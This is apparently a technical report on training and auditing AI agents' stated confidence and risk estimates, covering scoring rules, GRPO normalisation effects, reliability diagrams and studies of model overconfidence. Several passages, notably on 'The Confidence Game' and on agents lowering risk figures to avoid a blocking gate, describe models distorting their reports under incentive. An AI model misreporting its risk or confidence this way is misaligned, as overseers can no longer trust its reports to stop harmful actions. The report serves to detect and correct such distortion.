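Hathidara's shopping experiment is the strongest evidence that the formula hardly matters. Models trained with six different calibration rewards ranked cases about equally well. The 95% intervals for AUROC overlap heavily, running from 0.82 to 0.90 for the Brier reward and from 0.79 to 0.89 for the improper absolute gap. Retraining with a different random seed lowered the Brier reward's AUROC to as little as 0.823, below the absolute gap's 0.839. Without any calibration reward, the AUROC was 0.56. Hathidara concludes that having a calibration term matters more than its form.

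That may be true of ranking, but AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, not their level, so it can't show whether they collapse to 0 and 1, as expected in theory under the absolute gap. Suppose an agent claimed 100% confidence on 80% of the steps from successful attempts and 12% of the steps from failed ones, and 0% on all the others. Its AUROC would be 0.84, the same as the measured figure (own calculation). To test the theory, a researcher would need to look at the reported numbers themselves.

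Another of Hathidara's experiments on the shopping data tests whether reports follow the mid-scale bonus, which should pull them towards one half. They moved in that direction. The share of stated confidences between 20% and 80% rose from 64% without the bonus to 93% with the largest bonus tested, and AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56.

### Levels on the live agent

The live household agent is a better test of the size of the effect. Much of the fall in its ECE came from learning that success is rare. An agent that always reported the base rate across all steps would have an average Brier penalty of about 0.05, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents.

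The first three steps are more informative, because about a fifth of them belonged to successful attempts. The table compares the agent's average confidence on these steps with what each reward formula implies. The "spread bonus" rewards reporting a confidence far from the group's average. The author derived the last column, assuming that attempts at the same task are independent.

| Reward | Average confidence | Attempts that succeeded | Confidence implied by the formula |
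|---|---|---|---|
| Brier with mid-scale bonus | 18.9% | 19.4% | 28% |
| Balanced Brier with mid-scale bonus | 18.3% | 19.7% | 30% or more |
| Brier with spread bonus | 11.0% | 18.9% | 19% or more |
| Balanced Brier with spread bonus | 10.0% | 20.3% | 14% or more |

The mid-scale bonus produced higher confidence than the spread bonus, as it should. But all four agents were less confident than their formulas implied, and balancing made almost no difference. Two agents were well calibrated on average even though their rewards were biased, while the other two overstated their risk of failure.

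With the first reward, average confidence during training started at 71% and fell to about 15%, passing the implied level on the way down, so stopping too early doesn't explain the shortfall. It may have happened because the same weights produce the confidence at every step. Failed attempts run much longer than successful ones, so most training steps come from failures, and lowering confidence on late steps may also have lowered it on early ones. There was only one run of each version and no pure Brier agent for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the bonuses or to chance.

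The agent learned something useful besides the base rate. Before training, its most likely answer at the first step was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks in one test. Training raised the AUROC at that step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The gain came from predicting which tasks would fail. Hathidara found no clear improvement when comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. An agent like this might warn that large migrations are dangerous without detecting that the current one is going wrong.

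### Proper rewards that leave different biases

Tan and colleagues ordered eight rewards by how heavily each penalizes overconfidence, trained models with them, and measured accuracy minus average confidence. The most lenient is the correctness-only reward, which ignores confidence. It is followed by three versions of Overconfidence-k, a proper rule that is more lenient when k is larger, and then by RLCR's Brier reward. The strictest are two versions of Underconfidence-k and the Brier-log hybrid.

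Models trained at the lenient end tended to be more overconfident than those trained at the strict end. On BigMath, the correctness-only model was the most overconfident and the Overconfidence-1000 model slightly less so, while the Brier and hybrid models were well calibrated. The trend held across datasets and three small models from two families, except for Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath. That model often gave answers in an invalid format, which lowered its measured accuracy and distorted the comparison with its confidence.

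Apart from the correctness-only reward, all these rules have the same unique best report. They differ in how much a model loses by missing it. The table shows the expected loss for an agent that believes its migration has a 10% risk of harm (own calculation):

| Reward | Loss from reporting 1% | Loss from reporting 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| Brier | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |
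| Brier-log hybrid | 0.140 | 0.026 |

The penalty for understating the risk is about 200 times as large under the hybrid as under Overconfidence-1000. Language models usually start out overconfident, so a rule that penalizes understatement only weakly may leave much of that bias in place when training stops.

Scatter in the reports can also shift their average. Suppose the agent aims for some number but reports one 5 percentage points above or below it with equal probability. Under the Brier penalty, it should still aim for its belief of 10%. The hybrid penalizes reports that are too low more than reports that are too high, so under it the agent should aim for about 12% (own derivation). Longer training would help distinguish this effect from leftover overconfidence, because it should remove the overconfidence but not a shift caused by persistent scatter.

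Together, the two studies suggest that the form of a reward has little effect on how well a model ranks risks but does affect how high the risks it reports are, which matters to a developer who sets a gate at 20%.

### When the training algorithm undoes the formula

A proper formula can also fail because of how the training algorithm processes the score. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is harmless, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division makes models overconfident when outcomes are partly random.

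Suppose a group of reports on one migration clusters around r, with a small spread s, and the program scores them all against the same outcome. If harm happens, their penalties have a spread of about s × −H′(r). If it doesn't, the spread is about s × N′(r). Dividing each penalty by the spread for its outcome changes the slopes to −1/s after harm and 1/s after no harm, so the expected slope is

−p/s + (1 − p)/s = (1 − 2p)/s.

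This is the slope of the absolute gap apart from the factor 1/s, so the division makes any smooth, strictly proper penalty push reports to 0 or 1, as the absolute gap does (own derivation, ignoring the small constant that GRPO adds to the divisor). At a report of 10%, a proper penalty changes nine times as fast after harm as after no harm to make up for harm being nine times rarer, and the division removes this difference in speed.

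Bereket and Leskovec observed this collapse in a simulation. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each category with a hidden probability of "yes", and trained a minimal model to choose a forecast from 1% to 99% under a log reward. With standard GRPO, the model chose 1% for every category below one half and 99% for every category above it. The ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed the division. Accuracy at a threshold of one half was 75% in both cases, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

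They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on cells. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292. Removing the division by the group's standard deviation reduced it to 0.036 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72. Two other training algorithms that don't use this division gave similar results to the modified GRPO.

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to events with more than two outcomes, where the division has the same effect as dividing each outcome's probability by the spread of its scores and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Depending on those spreads, this can make forecasts too extreme, too even, or shifted towards the wrong outcome. In their experiments on news events, forecasts became too extreme under both Brier and log rewards. Forecast scores worsened during training, mainly because calibration got worse, while the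 outcome rated most likely was correct about as often as before.

The problem remains when an agent's attempts have separate outcomes, as they often do. For example, six attempts at a risky migration might produce reports scattered by about 3 percentage points around 10%. The standard deviation of their Brier penalties is about 0.006 if no attempt causes harm and 0.30 if one does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the harmless group about 50 times as much weight as the group with harm, which again pushes reports towards 0 (own calculation).

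This could also help explain why Hathidara's six rewards gave such similar results on recorded data, where all eight reports in a group shared one recorded outcome. If training used GRPO's usual division, the smooth rewards would have behaved more alike, although the rewards for format and for matching the recorded action would have weakened the effect (own derivation). The algorithm did make a large difference on the same data. With a reward for ranking plus the mid-scale bonus, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide, reached 0.80 and 0.88.

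Removing the division fixes the problem. Tan and colleagues trained without it, and the formula for Hathidara's live agent only subtracts averages. A developer who has checked that a penalty is proper should therefore also check whether the training software applies the division.

### Numbers that the model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had three models answer a set of mathematics questions, sampling ten answers to each. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their confidence was mostly high even when the answer was wrong.

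It has been proved that training pushes a model towards or away from a number in proportion to how often the model states it. Suppose a model believes the risk is 10% but reports 1% in 98 cases out of 100 and 10% in the other two. Under the Brier penalty, the push towards 10% is about one-thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model reported each number half the time (own calculation). The reward still favours the honest report, but training may end before the model adopts it.

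Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that it continued to use only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, didn't rise. On the mathematics test sets, though, the trained model's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

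Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result, which is 1 or 0. The model then learns from equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it imitates the reasoning only of correct ones. The table shows the effect on RLCR:

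| | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for the four other calibration methods they tried, without reducing average accuracy. It clearly helps, but it is less certain that starting with a narrow range of confidence keeps a model's confidence at the ends of the scale. The version of GRPO that Wang and colleagues describe divides by the standard deviation, which could also have that effect. A narrow start doesn't always prevent learning, either. Hathidara's agent began by saying 50% at the first step of every task and still learned to distinguish between tasks.

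### Labels that miss the harm

If the log records the outcome incorrectly, a proper penalty rewards the agent for predicting what the log will record, not what will actually happen. Tan and colleagues mention such errors as a limitation of their work, because mistakes in marking answers can affect the model's confidence.

Suppose the log misses a share m of harms and wrongly records harm after a share f of harmless migrations. The best report is then

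r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f (own derivation).

With m at 30% and no false alarms, an agent that believes the risk is 10% does best to report 7%. If 2% of harmless migrations also trigger a false alarm, the best report is 8.8%. At the same error rates, the best report for a migration with a 1% risk is 2.7%. False alarms matter more when harm is rare, because more of the cases are harmless and can be mislabeled.

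A developer who knows both error rates can recover the belief of a fully trained agent with p = (r − f)/(1 − m − f). This doesn't work if the error rates differ between kinds of migration. Suppose small migrations cause harm 2% of the time and large ones 18%, but the log records 90% of the harms from small migrations and only 10% from large ones. The recorded rate is then 1.8% for both. An agent trained on this log would do best to report the same risk for both, even if it knew that large migrations were far more dangerous (own calculation). Carefully checking a random sample of outcomes from each kind would reveal the difference.

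### Incentives described in the prompt

Models can also respond to an incentive they only read about. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model that it would earn a fee whenever a user delegated a task to it, even if it failed the task. The user sees the model's stated confidence before deciding whether to delegate, and learns the result only if she does. If the model fails after a confident claim, the failure can damage its reputation and cost it later fees.

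In the first experiment, the prompt gave the model its true chance of success, so any false report had to come from the incentive rather than a poor estimate. The model could report only high or low confidence. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably complete. The rate of false claims was at least 50% in 75 of the 100 combinations of reputation and concern for future fees.

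Game theory predicts the direction of these reports better than their size. Where a purely self-interested agent would always claim high confidence, the model did so on 72% of the hard tasks. Its choices nearly always matched its own estimates of what it would earn. But on average it estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a confident claim, when she was certain to accept. The model was therefore more honest than theory predicts partly because it misjudged the user.

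In a second experiment, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. When Arghal and colleagues asked for its confidence directly, its average confidence was 82.2% and its accuracy was 72.6%, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. Under the game's incentives, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers also fell from 28.5 points to 13.9, so the reports became less useful for deciding which answers to trust. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%, accuracy was 86.8% without the game and 74.0% with it.

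The fee in the game rewards exaggeration, and the model exaggerated without any training on it. The game has no proper scoring rule, so it doesn't test whether models follow one. An agent faces a similar incentive when its prompt includes both an instruction to finish a migration and a warning that a high risk report will block it. Training with a Brier penalty beforehand might not prevent the agent from acting on that incentive.

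People don't always follow a proper rule either, even when someone explains it to them. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a computer would choose a red urn and then asked them to state that probability. A report of q gave them a chance of winning $8, equal to 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. This is the Brier penalty converted into a chance of winning, so anyone who wants the best chance does best by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

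Students who saw these figures often gave false reports, usually too close to one half. When Danz and colleagues withheld the figures, false reports were much less common and showed no systematic bias. In a third group, who learned about the rewards gradually through feedback, false reports started at the lower rate and rose to the higher one. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports an error rate above 40% with full information and says only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review, concludes that the most popular ways of rewarding people for stating their beliefs discourage honesty in practice.

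The weak incentive under the Brier penalty may partly explain why students shift their reports toward 50%. A student who knows that the probability is 80% has an 84% chance of winning by reporting 80% and an 83% chance by reporting 70%. Reporting 70% also raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the less likely urn comes up. An agent with the same bias would overstate the probability of rare harms.

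These results don't show that a language model would react to an explained scoring rule as students do. But developers can run the same comparison on an agent by asking it to report risks they already know, with and without a description of the penalty in the prompt. If the description makes the reports less accurate, developers should leave it out.

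## How to check reported risks against what happened

An agent trained on a proper penalty can still report the wrong risks, so someone has to compare its reports with what happened. If they settle the definitions after seeing the outcomes, they can easily pick ones that make the agent look more accurate than it is.

### Before the first outcome

The first step is to write down what counts as harm and how long to wait for it. For the migration, harm might mean any customer record lost or altered by mistake and noticed within 30 days. A one-day window would be too short to catch a deleted column that nobody needs until the end of the month. Software should then store every report before the action starts, along with the time, the kind of action and the version of the agent.

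Whoever judges the outcomes should not see the reports. Suppose every migration has a 10% risk of harm, but reviewers who see a report of 20% or more search harder and find 90% of the harms, compared with 50% after lower reports. The log will then show harm rates of 9% and 5%, so the higher reports will seem to identify riskier migrations when the risk is the same (own calculation). In medicine, reviewers who use the *PROBAST+AI* checklist (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) check that the people who assessed patients' outcomes did not know the data behind the predictions, and that the time between prediction and outcome was appropriate. An older version, the *PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool) statement*, also includes a question about whether researchers defined the outcome in advance.

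Developers should count missing reports separately. Hathidara treats an unreadable confidence as 50%, and on the recorded shopping tasks the untrained model gave a readable confidence only 8% of the time. The model's AUROC of 0.50 therefore probably reflects missing answers more than inaccurate ones. Blocked actions are also missing from the log unless the developer audits a random share of them. Without those audits, the results apply only to actions that ran.

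### Drawing the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each reported risk on the horizontal axis and the share of actions given that risk that caused harm on the vertical axis. If the agent is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Agent B, from the start of the report, reported a 20% risk for each of 100 small migrations, of which 2 caused harm, and a 50% risk for each of 100 large ones, of which 18 did. The 95% intervals for the true harm rates are about 0.2% to 7% for the small migrations and 11% to 27% for the large ones (own calculation). Both reported risks are far above these intervals, so 200 migrations are enough to show that Agent B exaggerates.

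Most agents report more than two different risk values, so the analyst has to group similar reports. Equal-width bins are the usual method, but the results can depend heavily on the number of bins. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* shows this with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, where changing from 9 bins to 10 or 11 gave drastically different diagrams.

The paper recommends isotonic regression, which forms the groups from the data. It assumes only that the harm rate never falls as the reported risk rises. Suppose an agent reports risks of 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, each for 50 migrations, and the harm rates are 4%, 10%, 6% and 20%. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups into one group of 100 migrations with a harm rate of 8%. It keeps merging until the rates are in order, which takes one merge here (own calculation).

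The diagram also needs a band to show the effect of chance. A consistency band around the diagonal shows how far a perfectly calibrated agent's points would stray, so it is better for judging whether the agent is miscalibrated at all. A confidence band is better for judging how dangerous the actions might be, because it surrounds the measured points and shows where the true harm rates may lie.

Both bands assume that the cases are independent, but all the steps in an attempt share one outcome. Ten attempts with 30 steps each produce 300 reports but only ten outcomes. Hathidara calculated intervals for the live agent by resampling whole tasks. For the recorded data, Hathidara resampled single steps and acknowledges that this makes the intervals too narrow.

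### Splitting the Brier penalty

The average Brier penalty mixes miscalibration with the difficulty of the prediction. In 1973 Murphy separated the two by grouping cases with the same report:

Brier penalty = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's report and its harm rate, so despite the name a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's harm rate and the overall rate, and a higher value is better. Both averages weight each group by its size. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall harm rate, and the agent's reports don't affect it. The table applies the formula to the same 200 migrations (own calculation):

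| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, always 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| Agent B | 0.0674 | 0.0064 | 0.0900 | 0.1510 |
| Agent B, corrected in code | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0900 | 0.0836 |

Agent B's whole problem is reliability, which code can repair. Agent A's is resolution, which code can't.

Separating miscalibration from the rest of the penalty can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* compares four methods of forecasting rain at Niamey, where always giving the overall frequency would have had a Brier penalty of 0.244. A leading European weather model did worse, at 0.266, and two statistical methods did better, at 0.234 and 0.232. But miscalibration accounted for 0.066 of the weather model's penalty. Without it, the model would have scored 0.200, ahead of the two statistical methods at 0.212 and 0.214 (own calculation).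 These corrected scores are somewhat optimistic because the same 86 days were used to calculate both the correction and the score.

Small groups inflate resolution. If every report is different, each group holds one action and its harm rate is either 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, as if the agent had known every outcome in advance. The paper avoids this by using the groups from isotonic regression.

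### Comparing with cheap predictors

The simplest comparison is with a forecaster that always reports the base rate. Corrected Agent B does 7% better than this forecaster, and uncorrected Agent B does 68% worse (own calculation). The base rate should come from earlier data, because the log being scored contains the outcomes being predicted.

This comparison can make a large improvement look smaller. Over the first three steps, Hathidara's training cut the live household agent's Brier penalty from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, depending on the reward. Always stating the success rate would have scored about 0.16 (own calculation), which the version at 0.137 clearly beat but the version at 0.157 barely did.

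An agent should also beat any predictor that costs nothing to compute. Failed attempts tend to run long, so the step number alone says a lot about whether an attempt will fail. Hathidara combined it with the length of the agent's output and compared AUROCs on recorded data:

| Tasks | Trained confidence | Step number and output length | Trained confidence with both effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
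| Household | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| Text games | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| Shopping | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The simple predictor did better on two of the three sets of tasks. The last column shows that the trained agent had still learned something else, because the untrained agent's confidence fell to between 0.48 and 0.53 after the same adjustment. For migrations, table size and whether a backup exists would be natural predictors to compare against.

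Comparing only reports from the same step removes the advantage of knowing the step number, and comparing only attempts at the same task removes differences in difficulty. Training raised the AUROC within tasks by 0.07 over the first three steps in text games, but not on the household tasks.

### How many actions rare harms need

If an agent runs 300 migrations without harm, the true risk per migration could still be about 1%, since a 1% risk would produce no harm in 300 attempts about 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the risk is roughly 3 divided by the number of harmless migrations, so it takes about 3,000 of them to support a reported risk of 0.1%.

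Detecting that an agent has understated a small risk is just as demanding. Suppose it reports 1% every time when the real risk is 2%, and the auditor raises an alarm only at a number of harms that an accurate agent would reach less than 5% of the time (own calculation):

| Actions | Expected harms at 1% | Expected harms at 2% | Harms needed for an alarm | Chance of catching the 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
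| 100 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 300 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 85% |

Few teams run a thousand migrations, so they have to pool similar actions, such as all changes to live databases. Pooling can hide errors that cancel out. For example, an agent might report a 1% risk for each of 1,000 migrations, when the 500 on test copies carry no risk and the 500 on live databases carry a 2% risk. About ten harms will follow, which matches the overall reported risk, even though the agent reported only half the true risk for the live databases.

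An auditor should therefore choose the pools before seeing the outcomes, show the results for each large subgroup, and keep different versions of the agent apart. Each pool should also have the same mix of actions as real use, with no extra harmful cases added.

### Telling a distorted report from a mistaken one

Suppose an agent reports 2% for migrations that go wrong 10% of the time. It may believe 2%, or it may believe 10% and report 2% because the lower figure earns more reward. Better information would fix the first problem and a better incentive would fix the second, but the log looks the same in both cases. Economists have the same difficulty with people. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that the standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one for whom errors in one direction are worse.

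An auditor can ask two copies of an AI agent for the same forecast, one with the incentive and one without it, as in *The Confidence Game*. Economists usually can't do this with the people they study. This comparison doesn't require outcomes, so it works even when harm is rare. If the difference between the paired reports has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 100 migrations are enough to measure the average shift to within about 2 points (own calculation). Finding no shift doesn't prove honesty, because training may have taught the agent to give a low figure with or without the incentive.

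Reports can be checked more firmly when the true risk is known. In an experiment with red and blue urns, Danz and colleagues recorded false reports in 41.5% of cases when students saw the details of the reward and 21.7% when they didn't. Only the excess over 21.7% counts as distortion, because that is the error rate to expect without a visible incentive. Giving students a calculator that worked out their overall chance of winning cut the rate to 32.5%, so part of the excess probably came from difficulty with the arithmetic. Danz and colleagues also showed students the possible rewards without asking for a belief, and most failed to choose the best one. An agent that fails the same test can't be following the formula deliberately, though training may still have shaped its reports.

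A developer who controls training can also change the formula and see whether the reports change. With a weight of 3 on harm, for example, an honest report of 10% should rise to 25%. If it rises only to 15%, it has moved 42% of the predicted distance on the log-odds scale (own derivation). If it doesn't rise at all, the formula probably isn't causing any bias the audit finds.

### Estimating the loss that the reports would minimise

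One can also infer a loss formula from the reports. In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) assume that a forecaster minimises a loss that may penalise errors in one direction more than the other, and estimate the ratio of the penalties from past errors. They later published the method in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (2005).

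In the simplest version, the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and the estimate depends only on how many forecasts were too high and how many were too low. The International Monetary Fund's same-year forecasts overstated the budget deficits of Italy, Japan, the UK and the US in 15 or 17 years out of 20. A forecaster who is too pessimistic in 15 out of 20 forecasts is behaving as if understating a deficit were three times as bad as overstating it. Across all the countries and forecasts tested, Elliott and colleagues rejected rational forecasting in 36 cases when they assumed both kinds of error were equally bad, but in only seven when they allowed one to be worse than the other. With about 20 forecasts per series, the tests could easily have missed some irrational forecasting.

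The method is for continuous outcomes, but it has a simple equivalent for the squared penalty with a weight w on harm. When the reported risks r are the best ones under that penalty, w times the sum of (1 − r) over harmful actions equals the sum of r over harmless ones. For Agent B, these sums are 10.6 and 60.6, so the estimated weight is 60.6 / 10.6 ≈ 5.7 (own derivation).

If the developer trained Agent B with a weight of 3, the formula would explain part of the exaggeration but probably not all of it. If the developer used the plain Brier penalty, the cause must be the agent's beliefs, its training or another incentive. The estimate can't separate these causes, because an honest agent that overestimated the odds of harm by a factor of 5.7 would produce the same number. The estimate is also imprecise when harms are rare. The small migrations included only two harms, so the weight estimated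 from them alone could be anywhere from about 3 to about 100 (own calculation).

### Correcting the reports afterwards

Once there are enough outcomes, code can correct the reports without anyone knowing why they are wrong. Platt scaling has a convenient form when it works on log-odds:

corrected log-odds = a + b × reported log-odds.

A weight of 3 on harm adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds of every report, so setting a to −1.10 and b to 1 removes the bias exactly. The same type of correction also undoes class balancing. It only approximates the correction for Hathidara's mid-scale bonus, because the exact correction there is linear in probability, not log-odds (own derivation). Fitting a and b to real outcomes is safer than calculating them from the scoring formula, since agents often adapt only partly to the incentive.

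Isotonic regression can follow any rising curve but needs more data than Platt scaling. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, describe a monitor that scores the risk of an agent's planned tool calls with a small statistical model. They compared the two corrections on 60 synthetic plans. Platt scaling cut the ECE about 6.5-fold, to 0.013. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier penalty, 0.038 against 0.041, but they chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression can overfit such a small set. Overfitting is a greater danger when harms are rare. If each action has a 1% risk of harm, a set of 60 will include no harm more than half the time, and isotonic regression would then turn every reported risk into zero (own calculation).

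Either correction needs to be tested on later actions that were not used to fit it, and refitted when the agent, its reward or the mix of actions changes.

No correction can separate cases if the agent gave them the same number. Suppose an agent trained on the absolute gap has learned to report 0 for small and large migrations alike. Recalibration turns every 0 into 0.10, which is Agent A's report, and a gate still treats a 2% risk the same as an 18% one. Likewise, when Platt scaling improved DeepSeek's cancer-trial forecasts, every trial that DeepSeek had rated 0 still received the same corrected figure. To recover the differences, a developer would have to get new reports from the model, for example by averaging repeated answers or retraining it with a Brier penalty.

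## How well calibrated language models' risk predictions are

Fitting a correction to a model's risk predictions in code requires a log of outcomes, which a developer doesn't have on the first day. Until the log exists, the best guide is how far off other models' predictions have been without calibration training. The size of that error depends on what the models predict. A model that misjudges its chance of finishing a task may still forecast other events well, and its accuracy on either doesn't show whether it can foresee harm from its own actions.

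### Failure at the agent's own task

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. They asked each model to estimate its chance of completing command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or fixing a code repository, from the task description alone and before starting work. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its real success rate than one attempt would. The easier set, TBLite, has 100 tasks, and the harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has 89. This report's author calculated the average forecasts from the published gaps.

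| Model | Task set | Average forecast of success | Actual success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 |

Even the best result here is poor for a risk report. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 estimated its risk of failure at about 14%, but it failed 27% of the time. Its average Brier penalty was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. It would have received a penalty of 0.20 or less by always stating its overall success rate (own calculation).

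On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen's forecast may have reflected how hard the task looked more than what Qwen could do. Its forecast was closer on another task, where it gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used harder tasks and asked for estimates at several points. Three models attempted 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 100 lines across four files. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run or change it. Some of these agents gave their estimate before the repair began, and others after seeing the finished patch. A third group also saw the patch but was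 told to search for bugs before answering. The average estimates below were partly calculated for this report from the published gaps.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the repair | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
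| AUROC before the repair | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The average estimated chance of success is far too high in every case, and the estimates only weakly separate successful repairs from failed ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs put the chance of success at 70% or more, so a gate that passed every repair with a reported risk of 30% or less would have let most of the failures through. In all nine combinations of model and method, the Brier penalty was worse than it would have been if the model had always stated its overall success rate (own calculation).

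For all three models, estimates made before the repair ranked the cases slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the reviewers had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. But with only 100 tasks, the intervals are wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT's AUROC before the repair), so the difference could be due to chance.

### What a request to find bugs changes

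Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. When estimates are too high, lowering them improves calibration even if the reviewer hasn't noticed any problems. GPT-5.2-Codex seems to have lowered its estimates without distinguishing good repairs from bad ones, since they fell by 11 points for successful repairs and 12 for failed ones. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). This suggests that they found real problems, although neither difference was statistically significant.

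In one case, an ordinary reviewer thought a one-line addition looked sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer who searched for bugs noticed that a later function would leave the new field out of its output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Reviews that search for bugs cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, at $0.52 instead of $0.23 each.

Platt scaling calibrated GPT's predictions better than the bug prompt did, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.30. But 0.01 is lower than even perfectly calibrated forecasts would be expected to score. Over 100 tasks with a 35% success rate, their ECE would average about 0.04 by chance, even if they all fell in one bin (own calculation). The scaling curve may have been fitted to the same tasks used to test it.

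### Confidence during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues also had agents read the record of each attempt when it was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Between the quarter and three-quarter points, the average estimated chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which had by then become too pessimistic. The estimates fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more for the successes. An operator who stopped attempts when confidence fell would therefore have stopped successful ones as well as failing ones.

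*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten older OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

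The difference may come from which agent gives the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. But the models and tasks differed too, and neither study varied one of these factors alone.

Reviewing finished code is still hard for current models. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accept or reject code without knowing who wrote it. Each model reviewed 1,090 pairs of implementations, one wrong and one correct, written by the same author for the same request. On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The GPT models had the opposite problem, rejecting 41–58% of the correct code.

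These mistakes were hard to spot, since an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as complete. The experiment doesn't measure calibration, because the second model only accepted or rejected the code, and a probability might have revealed doubts. It does show that asking a second model whether code is right is a poor substitute for running it.

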